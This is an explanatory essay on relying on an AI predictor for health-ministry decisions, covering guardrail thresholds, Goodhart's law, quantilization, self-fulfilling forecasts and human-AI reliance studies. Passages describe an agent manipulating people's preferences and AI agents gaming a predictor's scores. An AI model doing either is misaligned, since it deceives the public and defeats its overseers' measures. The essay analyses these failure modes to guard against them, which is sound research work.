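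### How much risk, and compared with what?

Once people have defined H, they have to decide how much of it to tolerate. The guardrail uses a threshold for each answer, α (alpha). It calculates

rise = logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | answer withheld),

where logit p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and Q is the predictor's own estimate given the current context. If the rise is α or more, the guardrail withholds the answer. The overall threshold, A_safe, limits the rise across the whole series of answers, compared with never answering at all, and the exact posterior determines whether a predictor has exceeded it. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior, so the ministry can set α directly but can only aim at A_safe.

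The two thresholds can give very different results. Suppose the ministry asks for 100 forecasts about where to post nurses. H is the event that the only hospital in the north stops admitting patients this winter, and its initial probability is 0.1 per cent. Each forecast leads the ministry to move one nurse to the capital, which adds 0.05 to the log-odds of H. If α is 0.06, every forecast passes. The first raises the probability of H from 0.1 to about 0.105 per cent, which seems negligible.

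If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 5 over the 100 forecasts. This multiplies the odds by e^5, or about 148, and the probability that the hospital stops admitting patients reaches about 13 per cent.

The effects might not simply add up. Several forecasts could lead to the same transfer, or losing the last anaesthetist could matter more than losing the ten nurses before. The design lets the guardrail consider earlier releases, which would improve its estimate of each new step. But a rule that tests only the latest step can still approve every step.

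To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing A_safe among the answers, either by giving each a fixed share or by keeping a running total. If A_safe is 0.69, which allows the odds to double, each of 100 forecasts gets a fixed share of 0.0069, and the guardrail withholds all of them. With a running total, it releases the first 13 and withholds the rest. A district that asks in October uses up the allowance that another district needs in January, although nobody decided that October mattered more. If the ministry resets the total each month, 78 forecasts can pass in six months, and the probability of H reaches nearly 5 per cent.

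Both thresholds limit relative increases, so they allow the largest absolute increases where the danger is already high. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 0.1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, but it raises a probability of 20 per cent to 33 per cent. A ministry that wanted to protect its most vulnerable districts would therefore need to add an absolute limit. Aviation uses an absolute limit of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The 2025 proposal cites this as an example of good practice but acknowledges that nobody can yet measure AI risks so precisely.

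Lowering A_safe to make it stricter also has a drawback, because more predictors then count as dangerous and the safety theorem usually guarantees less. Bengio and colleagues say that their framework describes this trade-off but does not resolve it.

Finally, someone must decide what happens when the guardrail withholds an answer. The system could refer the matter to a person or use a simpler AI with narrower powers, or the ministry could repeat last winter's plan. This fallback also becomes the baseline for measuring harm, because the guardrail counts only harm beyond what would have happened without the answer. If last winter's plan left the remote villages unvaccinated, the resulting deaths are part of the baseline, and no threshold applies to them.

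### Can people ask the predictor what they value?

Officials who are unsure how to make these choices might hope to get the answers from the predictor, which would have learned from an enormous amount of writing about fairness and duty. They could ask it whether closing the village clinics would be wrong.

The Scientist AI's training data would contain moral claims as reports of what people say. If someone writes that torture is wrong, the dataset records that this person said so. Bengio and colleagues point out that everyone can agree on whether a person made a statement, even if they disagree about whether moral statements can be true. Some philosophers think they can, while non-cognitivists think moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Bengio and colleagues add that even if moral truths exist, the predictor, like human scientists, has no guarantee of finding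 them.

That caution seems right. When the dataset contains a disputed claim about a vaccine, the facts about the vaccine help explain laboratory results and hospital records as well as opinions. It is much less clear that the wrongness of closing a clinic would help explain anything except people's opinions about it. If it doesn't, upbringing and culture might explain the data just as well, and officials would learn little from a probability that the closure is wrong beyond what people tend to think.

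They can ask directly what people think. "At least 60 per cent of adults would say that the ministry was wrong to close the village clinics" is a valid statement, and a good forecast of it would be useful in a democracy. But people can approve of something bad. They may not know that the closures will lead to deaths, or they may know and not care, because they live in the capital. Their answers also depend on the wording, as the toddler's did.

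The ministry might do better to ask the predictor what people would say after a week of hearing evidence from both sides. This corrects for simple ignorance, but somebody has to choose the witnesses, the length of the discussion and the people who take part. One set of choices might lead to a forecast of 45 per cent approval and another to 65 per cent. Unless the ministry holds the discussion, nobody will learn whether either forecast was right.

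LawZero's plans for public access might block this question. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a safe public version could refuse questions about the behaviour of agents, to stop people from getting a drug recipe by asking what an expert chemist would do. Taken literally, that rule would also stop a citizens' group from asking what its neighbours would think of a policy. The ministry would presumably have fuller access, which would give it an advantage over the people it serves.

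The predictor could be more helpful with the factual part of a moral disagreement. Suppose two officials disagree about closing the clinics, and one expects 10 deaths from the closures while the other expects 200. A trustworthy forecast of 40 might end the argument. If it doesn't, they have learned that they disagree about what the deaths, or the savings, are worth.

### Changing what people want

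Even if a forecast captures what people want now, acting on it may change what they want later. MIRI's chapter calls one version of this the human manipulation problem. An agent that aims to satisfy human preferences has a reason to make those preferences easier to satisfy, for example by giving people a drug that makes them want only the drug. The agent may do this even if it has correctly identified whose preferences count.

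A predictor that has turned out as its designers intended has no reason to manipulate people, because its training doesn't reward it for satisfying anyone. This is an advantage over an agent, but people could still use the predictor to manipulate one another. Ministry officials could write 10,000 versions of a leaflet and send out whichever one the predictor forecasts will win the most support for closing the clinics. The predictor would give the ministry a much better tool for manipulating the public than it had before.

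A kind of manipulation can also happen when nobody intends it. Suppose the ministry asks the predictor which policy people will approve of most in five years. Today 70 per cent support keeping the clinics, and the predictor forecasts the same figure if they stay open. Support for closing them is 30 per cent, but the predictor forecasts 85 per cent if they close, because many villagers will have moved away and others will have forgotten what having a clinic nearby was like. The ministry chooses the policy with the higher forecast and closes the clinics.

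Nobody in this story wanted to change anyone's values, but policies that would change them scored higher on the query, and the ministry chose the one that changed them most. Selecting for any measure can similarly make it less reliable, but here the selection also changes the people whose approval is the measure.

The chapter describes an idea from Tom Everitt and colleagues that could help, which is to judge a situation using feedback from outside it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the feedback comes from the situation being judged, so a corrupted situation can get a good score from corrupted feedback. The ministry could instead describe the two futures to today's citizens and ask which they prefer. Those citizens would include people who still use the clinics, and the closures could not influence their answers.

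But today's citizens can be wrong too. Someone who feared a vaccine may be glad five years later to have had it, and a rule that counted only present opinions would ignore what that person had learned. Fornasiere and colleagues say that human values can be revised. The officials would want to count changes that come from learning and discount those that come from forgetting. The predictor might help them tell the two apart, for example by estimating how far approval would fall if people were reminded of what they had lost. But the officials would have to answer for themselves the moral question of whether it is acceptable to win approval by waiting for people to forget.

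### When the principals disagree

The ministry's officials disagree with one another, and its citizens disagree far more, though the example has so far treated the ministry as united. LawZero's overview describes human values as "notoriously difficult to specify, subject to revision, and far from universally shared", and gives this as one reason why even precise and transparent agents may conflict with human interests. Removing goals from the predictor avoids building one side's values into it, but its users still have to settle their differences. The safety case fixes an event and two thresholds, but does not explain how a divided group should choose them.

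Each group could define its own harm and have its own guardrail. If ten groups did so, and each guardrail withheld 10 per cent of the forecasts independently of the others, about 65 per cent of the forecasts would fail at least one. The ministry would then use its existing plan most of the time. This would favour the people whom that plan already serves, even though every group would seem to have an equal veto.

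A vote avoids that deadlock, but if the remote villages have 5 per cent of the population, they can lose every vote about their own clinics. Averaging gives each side a reason to exaggerate. If the capital wants α to be 0.10 and the villages want 0.02, the average is 0.06, but the villages could lower it to 0.05 by asking for zero.

The ministry and LawZero can also disagree. If LawZero built safeguards into every copy of the system to prevent its use in concentrating political power, it would have to decide how much power is too much. A health ministry that took emergency control of hospitals during a pandemic might exceed LawZero's limit while staying within its own country's law. Citizens might welcome an outside check on their government, or object that nobody elected LawZero. Both reactions seem reasonable, and making the predictor more accurate would not settle which should prevail.

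Institutions such as elections, courts and public inquiries already handle such conflicts, but they work only if people can see the choice that somebody made. Outsiders could seldom examine the hospital software's target. The Scientist AI could improve on this because Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to make its selections by explicit criteria that people can audit. The ministry could publish H, α and the fallback plan, but it would also have to explain them. A villager who reads that α is 0.06 is unlikely to realise that her hospital's chance of turning patients away could rise from 0.1 to 13 per cent without breaking the rule.

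## Why can an accurate forecast still lead to a bad choice?

The ministry can still choose badly even if it has decided which outcomes it cares about and its predictor is accurate on most questions. Its staff may generate thousands of plans and keep the one with the best forecast, which tests the predictor much more harshly than ordinary questions do. The forecast, or a decision based on it, may also change the predicted outcome.

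Goodhart's law applies to searching through plans. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways selecting for a measure can break its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### The best of 1,000 plans

Regressional Goodhart happens because a high score usually reflects both merit and luck. Suppose the staff write 1,000 plans whose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each estimate equals the plan's true value plus a random error, also with variance 1, so the estimates have variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

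The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the best-looking plan scores about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Merit and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of that 4.6 is error and the plan is worth only 2.3. Each estimate was as likely to be too low as too high, so the overestimate comes from picking the plan with the highest score.

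The overestimate grows as more plans are compared. The best of 10 plans scores about 2.2 and is worth 1.1, while the best of 10,000 scores 5.4 and is worth 2.7. *Valuing Winners* (2026) says Smith and Winkler introduced this effect in 2006 as the "optimizer's curse". A similar effect occurs in auctions. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the winning bids in a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases totaled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totaled $370 million, which suggests that many winners had overestimated what the leases were worth.

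A Bayesian estimate starts from the knowledge that most plans are worth close to 0. If the plans' true values and the errors in their scores have equal variances, it halves every score. The winner now scores 2.3 and is worth 2.3 on average, so the ministry should no longer expect to be disappointed. But the same plan wins, because halving all the scores leaves their order unchanged. The truly best of the 1,000 plans is worth 3.2 on average, and the ministry will usually miss it. The Bayesian estimate removes the overestimate but adds no information about which plan is best, which is why MIRI's chapter can call regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat while Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid it.

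The correction can improve the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a well-studied plan scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and a new plan scores 4 with an error variance of 4. The Bayesian correction multiplies the first score by 0.8 and the second by 0.2, giving 1.6 and 0.8, so the well-studied plan ranks higher.

### When the Bayesian correction fails

The Scientist AI's answers should already include this correction, but its accuracy depends on the prior. Suppose the plans' true values have a variance of 0.25, but the prior assumes 1. The best-looking of 1,000 plans then scores about 3.6. The ministry halves that score and expects 1.8, but gets only 0.7. The network's approximation errors add more noise after the correction, and a large search will favour plans whose scores are inflated by those errors.

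Companies face the same problem when they test many changes to a website and launch the ones that seem to work. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that a Bayesian correction reduced the resulting overestimates in simulations and in real tests at Meta. In an earlier paper with the same title, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warned that such methods are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection.

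Even a perfect prior corrects only the forecast of what the ministry chose to measure. If the query covers deaths up to 30 April, the ministry could choose a plan that delays infections until May, even though the forecast is accurate.

In the bell-curve example, more searching always helps, though by less than the scores suggest. That result depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the tails determine whether pushing a measure too far is useless (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful (the strong form).

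Suppose one plan in 100 contains a flaw that the predictor misses and that adds 10 to the plan's score. The flawed plans are otherwise average.

| Plans searched | Average value of the winner without flaws | Average value of the winner with flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

Searching 100 plans is worse than searching 20, because 20 plans usually include no flawed one, while 100 usually include one that wins because of its flaw. With 1,000 plans there are about ten flawed ones, so the staff at least end up with the best-looking of those. A Bayesian who knew about such flaws would distrust any score near 10, but in the ministry's case nobody knew about them.

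### Plans unlike most of the record

In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches plans for which the usual relationship between forecast and outcome no longer holds. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to the ministry's clinics. Suppose the number of lives saved rises steadily as the clinics become more fully booked, reaching 1,000 at 99 per cent, but then plunges to 0 at 100 per cent because one late delivery wrecks the whole schedule.

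If past bookings were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, a straight line fits the record well, with a typical error of 58 lives. The line's highest prediction is that booking the clinics completely will save 995 lives, when in fact it will save none. Errors this large were too rare in the record to affect the fit much, but choosing the booking level with the highest prediction leads to one.

Here the model was too simple. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases in which the model is right about everything people have observed, but the world works differently outside the observed range. The ministry would face such a case if it had never booked its clinics above 95 per cent.

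Bastani and colleagues also studied programmes that place refugees in cities where a model predicts they will find work. Published estimates of the rise in employment ranged from 22 to 75 per cent. The researchers built a simulation that resembled the American programme, with 43 locations, but in which no placement could do better than a random one. The standard method still produced estimated gains of about 60 per cent, using models that were accurate, stable and calibrated on the records. The real programmes may nevertheless work, and one of the teams behind them has since developed estimates that do not depend on the model.

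If the ministry asks a second predictor, trained on separate data, to assess the winning plan, this removes errors due to chance but not errors that both predictors share. Suppose almost all past refugees went to city B, and those with more schooling found work more easily. Suppose also that schooling actually helps equally in both cities. The records would look almost the same if schooling mattered only in B, so a cautious statistical model attributes part of the benefit to schooling in general and part to schooling in B specifically. It then predicts that people with little schooling would do better in city A, and that sending them there would produce a gain. A second model trained on fresh records divides the benefit in the same way, so it predicts the gain too.

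A Bayesian predictor whose prior favoured neither explanation could make the same forecast. Its forecasts would be right on average across many such problems if the prior were sound, but the ministry could not tell from the forecasts alone whether the prior was sound.

Actual outcomes provide a better check. If past placements were random, analysts can estimate the new plan's results from the refugees who happened to go where it would have sent them. This estimate is unbiased, but with 43 equally likely locations it is imprecise, because only about one refugee in 43 can be used. The ministry could instead try its winning plan in randomly chosen districts before adopting it everywhere. Researchers seem to check outcomes less often than they should. Of 55 relevant papers that Bastani and colleagues found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 used a model to evaluate decisions that a model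 had recommended.

### Shorter queues and the same number of deaths

Causal Goodhart can occur even when a plan is not extreme. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts fewer deaths in districts whose clinics have short queues, because short queues are a sign that a clinic has enough nurses. The ministry orders every clinic to send people home once they have waited an hour. The queues get shorter, but the clinics have no more nurses than before, and just as many people die.

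The forecast was accurate, but officials asked about districts that have short queues when they needed to ask about districts where someone has shortened them. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this failure can occur even when the regulator has no uncertainty and understands the original relationship correctly, because the regulator's action changes that relationship.

### Districts that write for the predictor

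In adversarial Goodhart, someone else exploits the measure. If the ministry funds whichever district plans get the best forecasts, a district manager can submit repeated drafts to the same predictor and learn which details to leave out. An AI agent trained against the predictor's scores could do this much faster.

The ministry can also create the incentive itself. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Suppose the ministry pays a bonus to districts whose forecast of recorded influenza deaths falls. A manager could start recording influenza deaths as pneumonia. Once the predictor had data reflecting the new practice, its forecast would correctly fall, because fewer influenza deaths would appear in the records.

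MIRI's chapter argues that adversaries can also arise without anyone introducing them, since a large enough space of options is bound to contain some that implement adversarial strategies. This seems a remote worry for vaccination plans written by officials, but a more serious one if the options are computer programs or the plans of capable AI systems. The chapter also suggests that the four kinds tend to appear in sequence as the search gets stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. A ministry that had dealt with disappointment among 20 plans would therefore have little evidence about what would happen with a million.

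### Choosing at random from the good plans

One response is to search less hard. MIRI's chapter describes a method called quantilization, which begins with a set of options that people trust on average, though perhaps not individually. The ministry ranks them by forecast, keeps the top fraction f, and picks one of those at random. If the average error over the whole trusted set is at most c, then the expected overestimate of the chosen plan is at most

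c / f.

Suppose the ministry has 1,000 trusted plans, and the forecasts overestimate the lives each will save by at most 5 on average, or 5,000 in total. In the worst case, all of that error lies in the plans the ministry keeps. If it keeps the top 100, the expected overestimate is at most 5,000/100, or 50 lives. The limit rises to 500 if it keeps the top ten, and to 5,000 if it takes only the best plan. A ministry willing to accept an expected overestimate of 50 lives should keep the top 10 per cent (f = 5/50).

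The bound is useful because it applies even when nobody knows which forecasts are wrong. In the example with hidden flaws, choosing at random from the top ten of 100 plans gives an average value of 1.1, compared with 0.8 for the top plan. But choosing at random gives worse results when the errors are harmless. Without the flaws, a random choice from the top 100 of 1,000 plans is worth about 1.2, compared with 2.3 for the top plan.

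People have to supply the trusted options, and MIRI's chapter gives no general method for finding them. The ministry could use plans that experienced officials wrote and would have been willing to carry out. It could not have a program generate a million variations and treat those as trusted, because the bound would depend on an average error that nobody had estimated. The average error also has to include the difference between the measured outcome and what the ministry wants. In a new kind of epidemic, there may be no trusted plans at all.

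The method is also easy to abandon. Each time f is lowered, the forecast for the chosen plan looks better, so the change seems to help until the choice falls on a plan that is badly wrong. An official who has to explain to the public why the ministry drew lots among 100 plans instead of choosing the one with the best forecast will be under pressure to lower f.

### When accurate medical models harm patients

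Quantilization limits the damage from searching too hard, but it does not help when a single forecast leads people to change the outcome, as often happens in medicine.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts survival for six months from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital is now withholding treatment from exactly the patients it helped.

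In an invented example, 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 70 per cent of the slow-growing group and 40 per cent of the fast-growing group survive for six months. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from the fast-growing group, and only 20 per cent of them then survive that long, so the policy causes 100 extra deaths within six months.

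A common test of such a model is discrimination, its ability to give higher scores to patients who survive than to those who don't. The usual measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. In this example it rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the gap between the two groups has widened. To the hospital's auditors, the model would appear to have improved since its introduction.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive conditions for this in a simple setting with two groups of patients. Doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and now they use the model to choose one group to treat. The mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with a good outlook, the model's discrimination (how well it separates patients with good and bad outcomes) will stay the same or rise. Using the model does harm if it leads doctors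 to stop treating a group that the treatment would have helped, or to start treating a group that the treatment hurts. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on past records.

A change in discrimination can therefore be good or bad news, depending on what doctors did before:

| Earlier policy | Whom doctors now treat | If discrimination rises | If discrimination falls |
|---|---|---|---|
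| Treat everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

Well-meaning auditors could easily make the mistake in the last row. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors successfully treat them, fewer of them have heart attacks than predicted, which makes the model look less accurate. A hospital might then withdraw the model even though it helped doctors prevent heart attacks.

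Calibration is no better a sign of success. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then for each group of patients either the treatment has not changed or the change makes no difference to the outcome. This is consistent with the guarantee that people who act on calibrated forecasts have no regret, because that guarantee compares actions while holding the outcome fixed. That assumption is reasonable for carrying an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, but not for radiotherapy, which can affect the patient's outcome.

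Real hospitals have more than two kinds of patient and less uniform policies than the researchers' simple setting, but the simulations produced harmful models even without extreme treatment effects. The problem also seems widespread. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) note that most prediction models are built from records in which some patients had already received the treatment the model is supposed to guide. A patient's risk may look low only because doctors have always treated similar patients.

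### Forecasts that change what they describe

A forecast can also affect its own outcome directly, if people hear it. Bengio and colleagues deal with this by treating each released answer as an intervention, meaning something that a person sets from outside and that can affect only what comes later. The predictor has to answer questions of the form "if the system were to release the answer q, how probable would y be?" A released answer q is self-consistent if

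q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q)).

The "do" marks the intervention. The equation requires the predictor to stand by the number after taking the effect of its release into account.

Suppose the chance of more than 2,000 influenza deaths is 60 per cent if the ministry publishes nothing. Publishing a forecast of q frightens people into getting vaccinated and reduces the chance to 0.6 − 0.5q. If the ministry published 60 per cent, the true chance would fall to 30 per cent. The only forecast that would be accurate once published is 40 per cent, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

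Other cases have more than one self-consistent forecast. Suppose nurses at the northern hospital will leave if the forecast chance of closure is above 50 per cent and stay otherwise. The hospital has a 90 per cent chance of closing if they leave and a 10 per cent chance if they stay. Forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent are both self-consistent, so whichever one the ministry publishes will be accurate. Accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer the 10 per cent forecast, even though publishing the 90 per cent forecast would probably lead to the hospital closing.

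Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the scaffold, whose audited criteria may favour the answer with less predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues mention the option of ignoring the consequences and picking the answer that makes the least definite claim about the future. That rule doesn't seem to settle the choice here, since 10 and 90 per cent are equally far from even odds. Preferring less harm does settle it, and makes the people who wrote the criteria partly responsible for whether the hospital stays open.

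Sometimes no forecast remains accurate once people react to it. Suppose people avoid a clinic whenever the forecast chance of a long queue is 50 per cent or more, and crowd into it otherwise. If the true chance is 20 per cent when they stay away and 80 per cent when they come, every forecast will be wrong. The scaffold can then only minimise the error, by forecasting 50 per cent when the true chance is 20.

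All this depends on the predictor accurately predicting what would happen after answers that nobody has released. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small, artificial cases of forecasts that affect their own outcomes to the training data. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting such counterfactual answers right is still an open problem.

### What the user has to ask

A forecast can correctly account for the effect of its own release and still lead to a bad decision. In the radiotherapy example, suppose doctors treat anyone whose forecast chance of survival is above 50 per cent. For patients with fast-growing tumours, a forecast of 40 per cent is not self-consistent, because doctors would withhold treatment and only 20 per cent would survive. The self-consistent forecast is 20 per cent. A system that released it would be perfectly accurate, but the patients would lose a treatment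 that would have helped them.

The guardrail could prevent this if somebody had named death within six months as a harm. Releasing the forecast raises the probability of such a death from 60 to 80 per cent, so a strict enough guardrail would withhold it, and the hospital would go on treating everyone. But the doctors would still not know which patients they could spare the side effects, which is what they wanted to find out.

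The decision requires estimates of each patient's chance of survival with radiotherapy and without it. For fast-growing tumours, the chances are 40 and 20 per cent. If they are 70 and 68 per cent for slow-growing tumours, the hospital should withhold radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours instead. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict survival both with and without treatment, and randomised trials in which only some doctors have access to the model.

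The ministry has to be just as careful about how it states its plans in a query. Suppose half of all winters are severe, and past ministries adopted an emergency plan in 80 per cent of severe winters and 20 per cent of mild ones. The plan reduces deaths from 3,000 to 2,400 in a severe winter and from 1,000 to 800 in a mild one. If officials enter "the ministry adopts the emergency plan" as an ordinary fact, the predictor may reasonably infer that the winter is probably severe. It would then forecast 2,080 deaths with the plan and 1,400 without it, and the officials would reject a plan that saves lives in every winter.

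When officials ask what would happen if the ministry adopted the plan regardless of how the winter looked, the adoption is no longer evidence about the winter. The predictor then forecasts 1,600 deaths with the plan and 2,000 without it. The two ways of asking would give the same answer if the query included everything that influenced the ministry's choice, but officials can rarely write all of that down.

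## How do people rely on better predictors in practice, and what does reliance do to them?

Even when the officials ask the right question and get a good answer from the predictor, they still have information it lacks, such as which hospital has just lost its only anaesthetist, and someone has to combine that information with the answer. Experiments with doctors and other users show how people do this, and a few studies track what happens to their skills afterwards. All of this research used AI systems other than the Scientist AI, so it is better evidence about the people than about the predictor.

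### Adding a person to a better AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together performed. The paper reports the results as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations.

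People working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The losses came from tasks at which the AI was better, where adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. Luck tends to inflate the better of two measured scores, which may account for some of the average shortfall but seems unlikely to explain a loss of half a standard deviation.

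One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems in the analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the ministry's officials may misjudge when to trust the predictor, because they consult it on questions they answer poorly themselves.

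Newer AI has not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract data. They covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI had a gain of 0.53 over people alone, and a loss of 0.35 compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. The second figure comes from far fewer experiments, because few researchers had also tested the AI alone. The three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

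The gap in diagnostic accuracy between doctors and AI can now be very large. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It was right on 83 per cent of very hard published cases, against 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. Hospitals would normally send such patients to specialists, so the more typical emergency cases are probably a fairer comparison. On those, the system scored 80 per cent against 47. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare. Still, if the pattern in the meta-analyses holds, a doctor's final say is most likely to lower accuracy when the gap is this large.

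### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how people weigh an AI's evidence against their own. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probabilities and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The researchers scored each answer against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

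The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Access to patients' histories, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved their answers towards the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a disease a low probability, but fell when it gave an intermediate one.

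Good's theorem rules this out for people who update properly, since free evidence should never make them expect to do worse. The radiologists must therefore have been misusing the evidence. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted their answers to the equation

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds before).

A perfect Bayesian would have b = 1 and d = 1, and would count only the evidence that the AI added to her own. The radiologists' estimated values were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. They also seemed to treat that evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

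An invented example shows how these two errors interact. A ministry epidemiologist starts with even odds of a severe winter, sees a rise in hospital admissions, and moves to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. The predictor uses the same admissions data and nothing else of importance, and it also gives 75 per cent. Its answer adds no new evidence, so she should stay at 75 per cent. If she treated it as new evidence at full weight, she would triple the odds again and reach 90 per cent. If she gave it a weight of 0.26, she would reach 80 per cent.

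If the predictor's 75 per cent had instead come from entirely separate evidence, such as a new strain spreading abroad, she should reach 90 per cent, but the same habit would again take her only to 80. The habit therefore makes her rely on the predictor too much in the first case and too little in the second.

She could avoid this by including what she knows in her query and letting the predictor do the combining. That works only for what she can put into words, and it leaves her without an opinion of her own to compare with the answer.

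### Overruling too rarely and too often

Overreliance means following an AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means ignoring it when it is right. One person can do both. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a doctor overrules 14 of its answers, ten of them right and four wrong. She gets 74 correct. If the hospital tells her to be more sceptical and she overrules twice as many answers in the same proportions, she gets 68. If she overrules half as many, she gets 77. Overruling helps only if the AI is wrong on more than half of the answers she rejects, so neither "trust it more" nor "trust it less" is good general advice.

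Overreliance may begin when people pay less attention to the evidence because they have a predictor's help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier experiments. In one, endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) moved their eyes less when an AI was marking suspicious growths. In the other, physicians reading mammograms became worse at detecting cancer when they expected help from an AI. An official who expects a forecast by noon may likewise read the morning's case reports less closely.

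The radiologists clearly gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and distrust doesn't seem to explain why. Only 16 per cent of those who answered a closing survey thought the AI was inaccurate. The radiologists had seen 50 worked examples and passed a comprehension test beforehand, and paying them for accuracy made no significant difference.

Experience may make some people less receptive to help from AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found that an AI tool helped inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists find more polyps but made no significant difference to experienced ones. They suggest that experienced endoscopists may be less enthusiastic about a tool meant to improve their performance, and report that some found its sound alerts disturbing. The experienced group seemed to have room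 to improve, since they initially found polyps in a smaller share of patients than the inexperienced group did. However, inexperienced endoscopists may overestimate the size of polyps, which would raise their figures on the measure used.

### What happens to skill

Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI once they were used to having it. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks polyps during colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

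Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If reliance on the AI caused the drop, about 60 in every 1,000 patients later examined without it had adenomas that the doctors missed but would previously have found.

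With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. This was less than they had found on their own before the AI was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. Anyone who compared only the days with and without the AI after its introduction would have concluded that it raised detection by about 3 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues point out that many randomised trials make this comparison and may therefore overstate how much AI helps.

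The study does not prove that the AI caused the decline. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been seeing different patients under different conditions. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but not for everything that might have changed. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination showed no sign of a fall.

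*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found no other study of medical AI with direct evidence of lost skill. It calls the Polish finding an early signal, which seems right.

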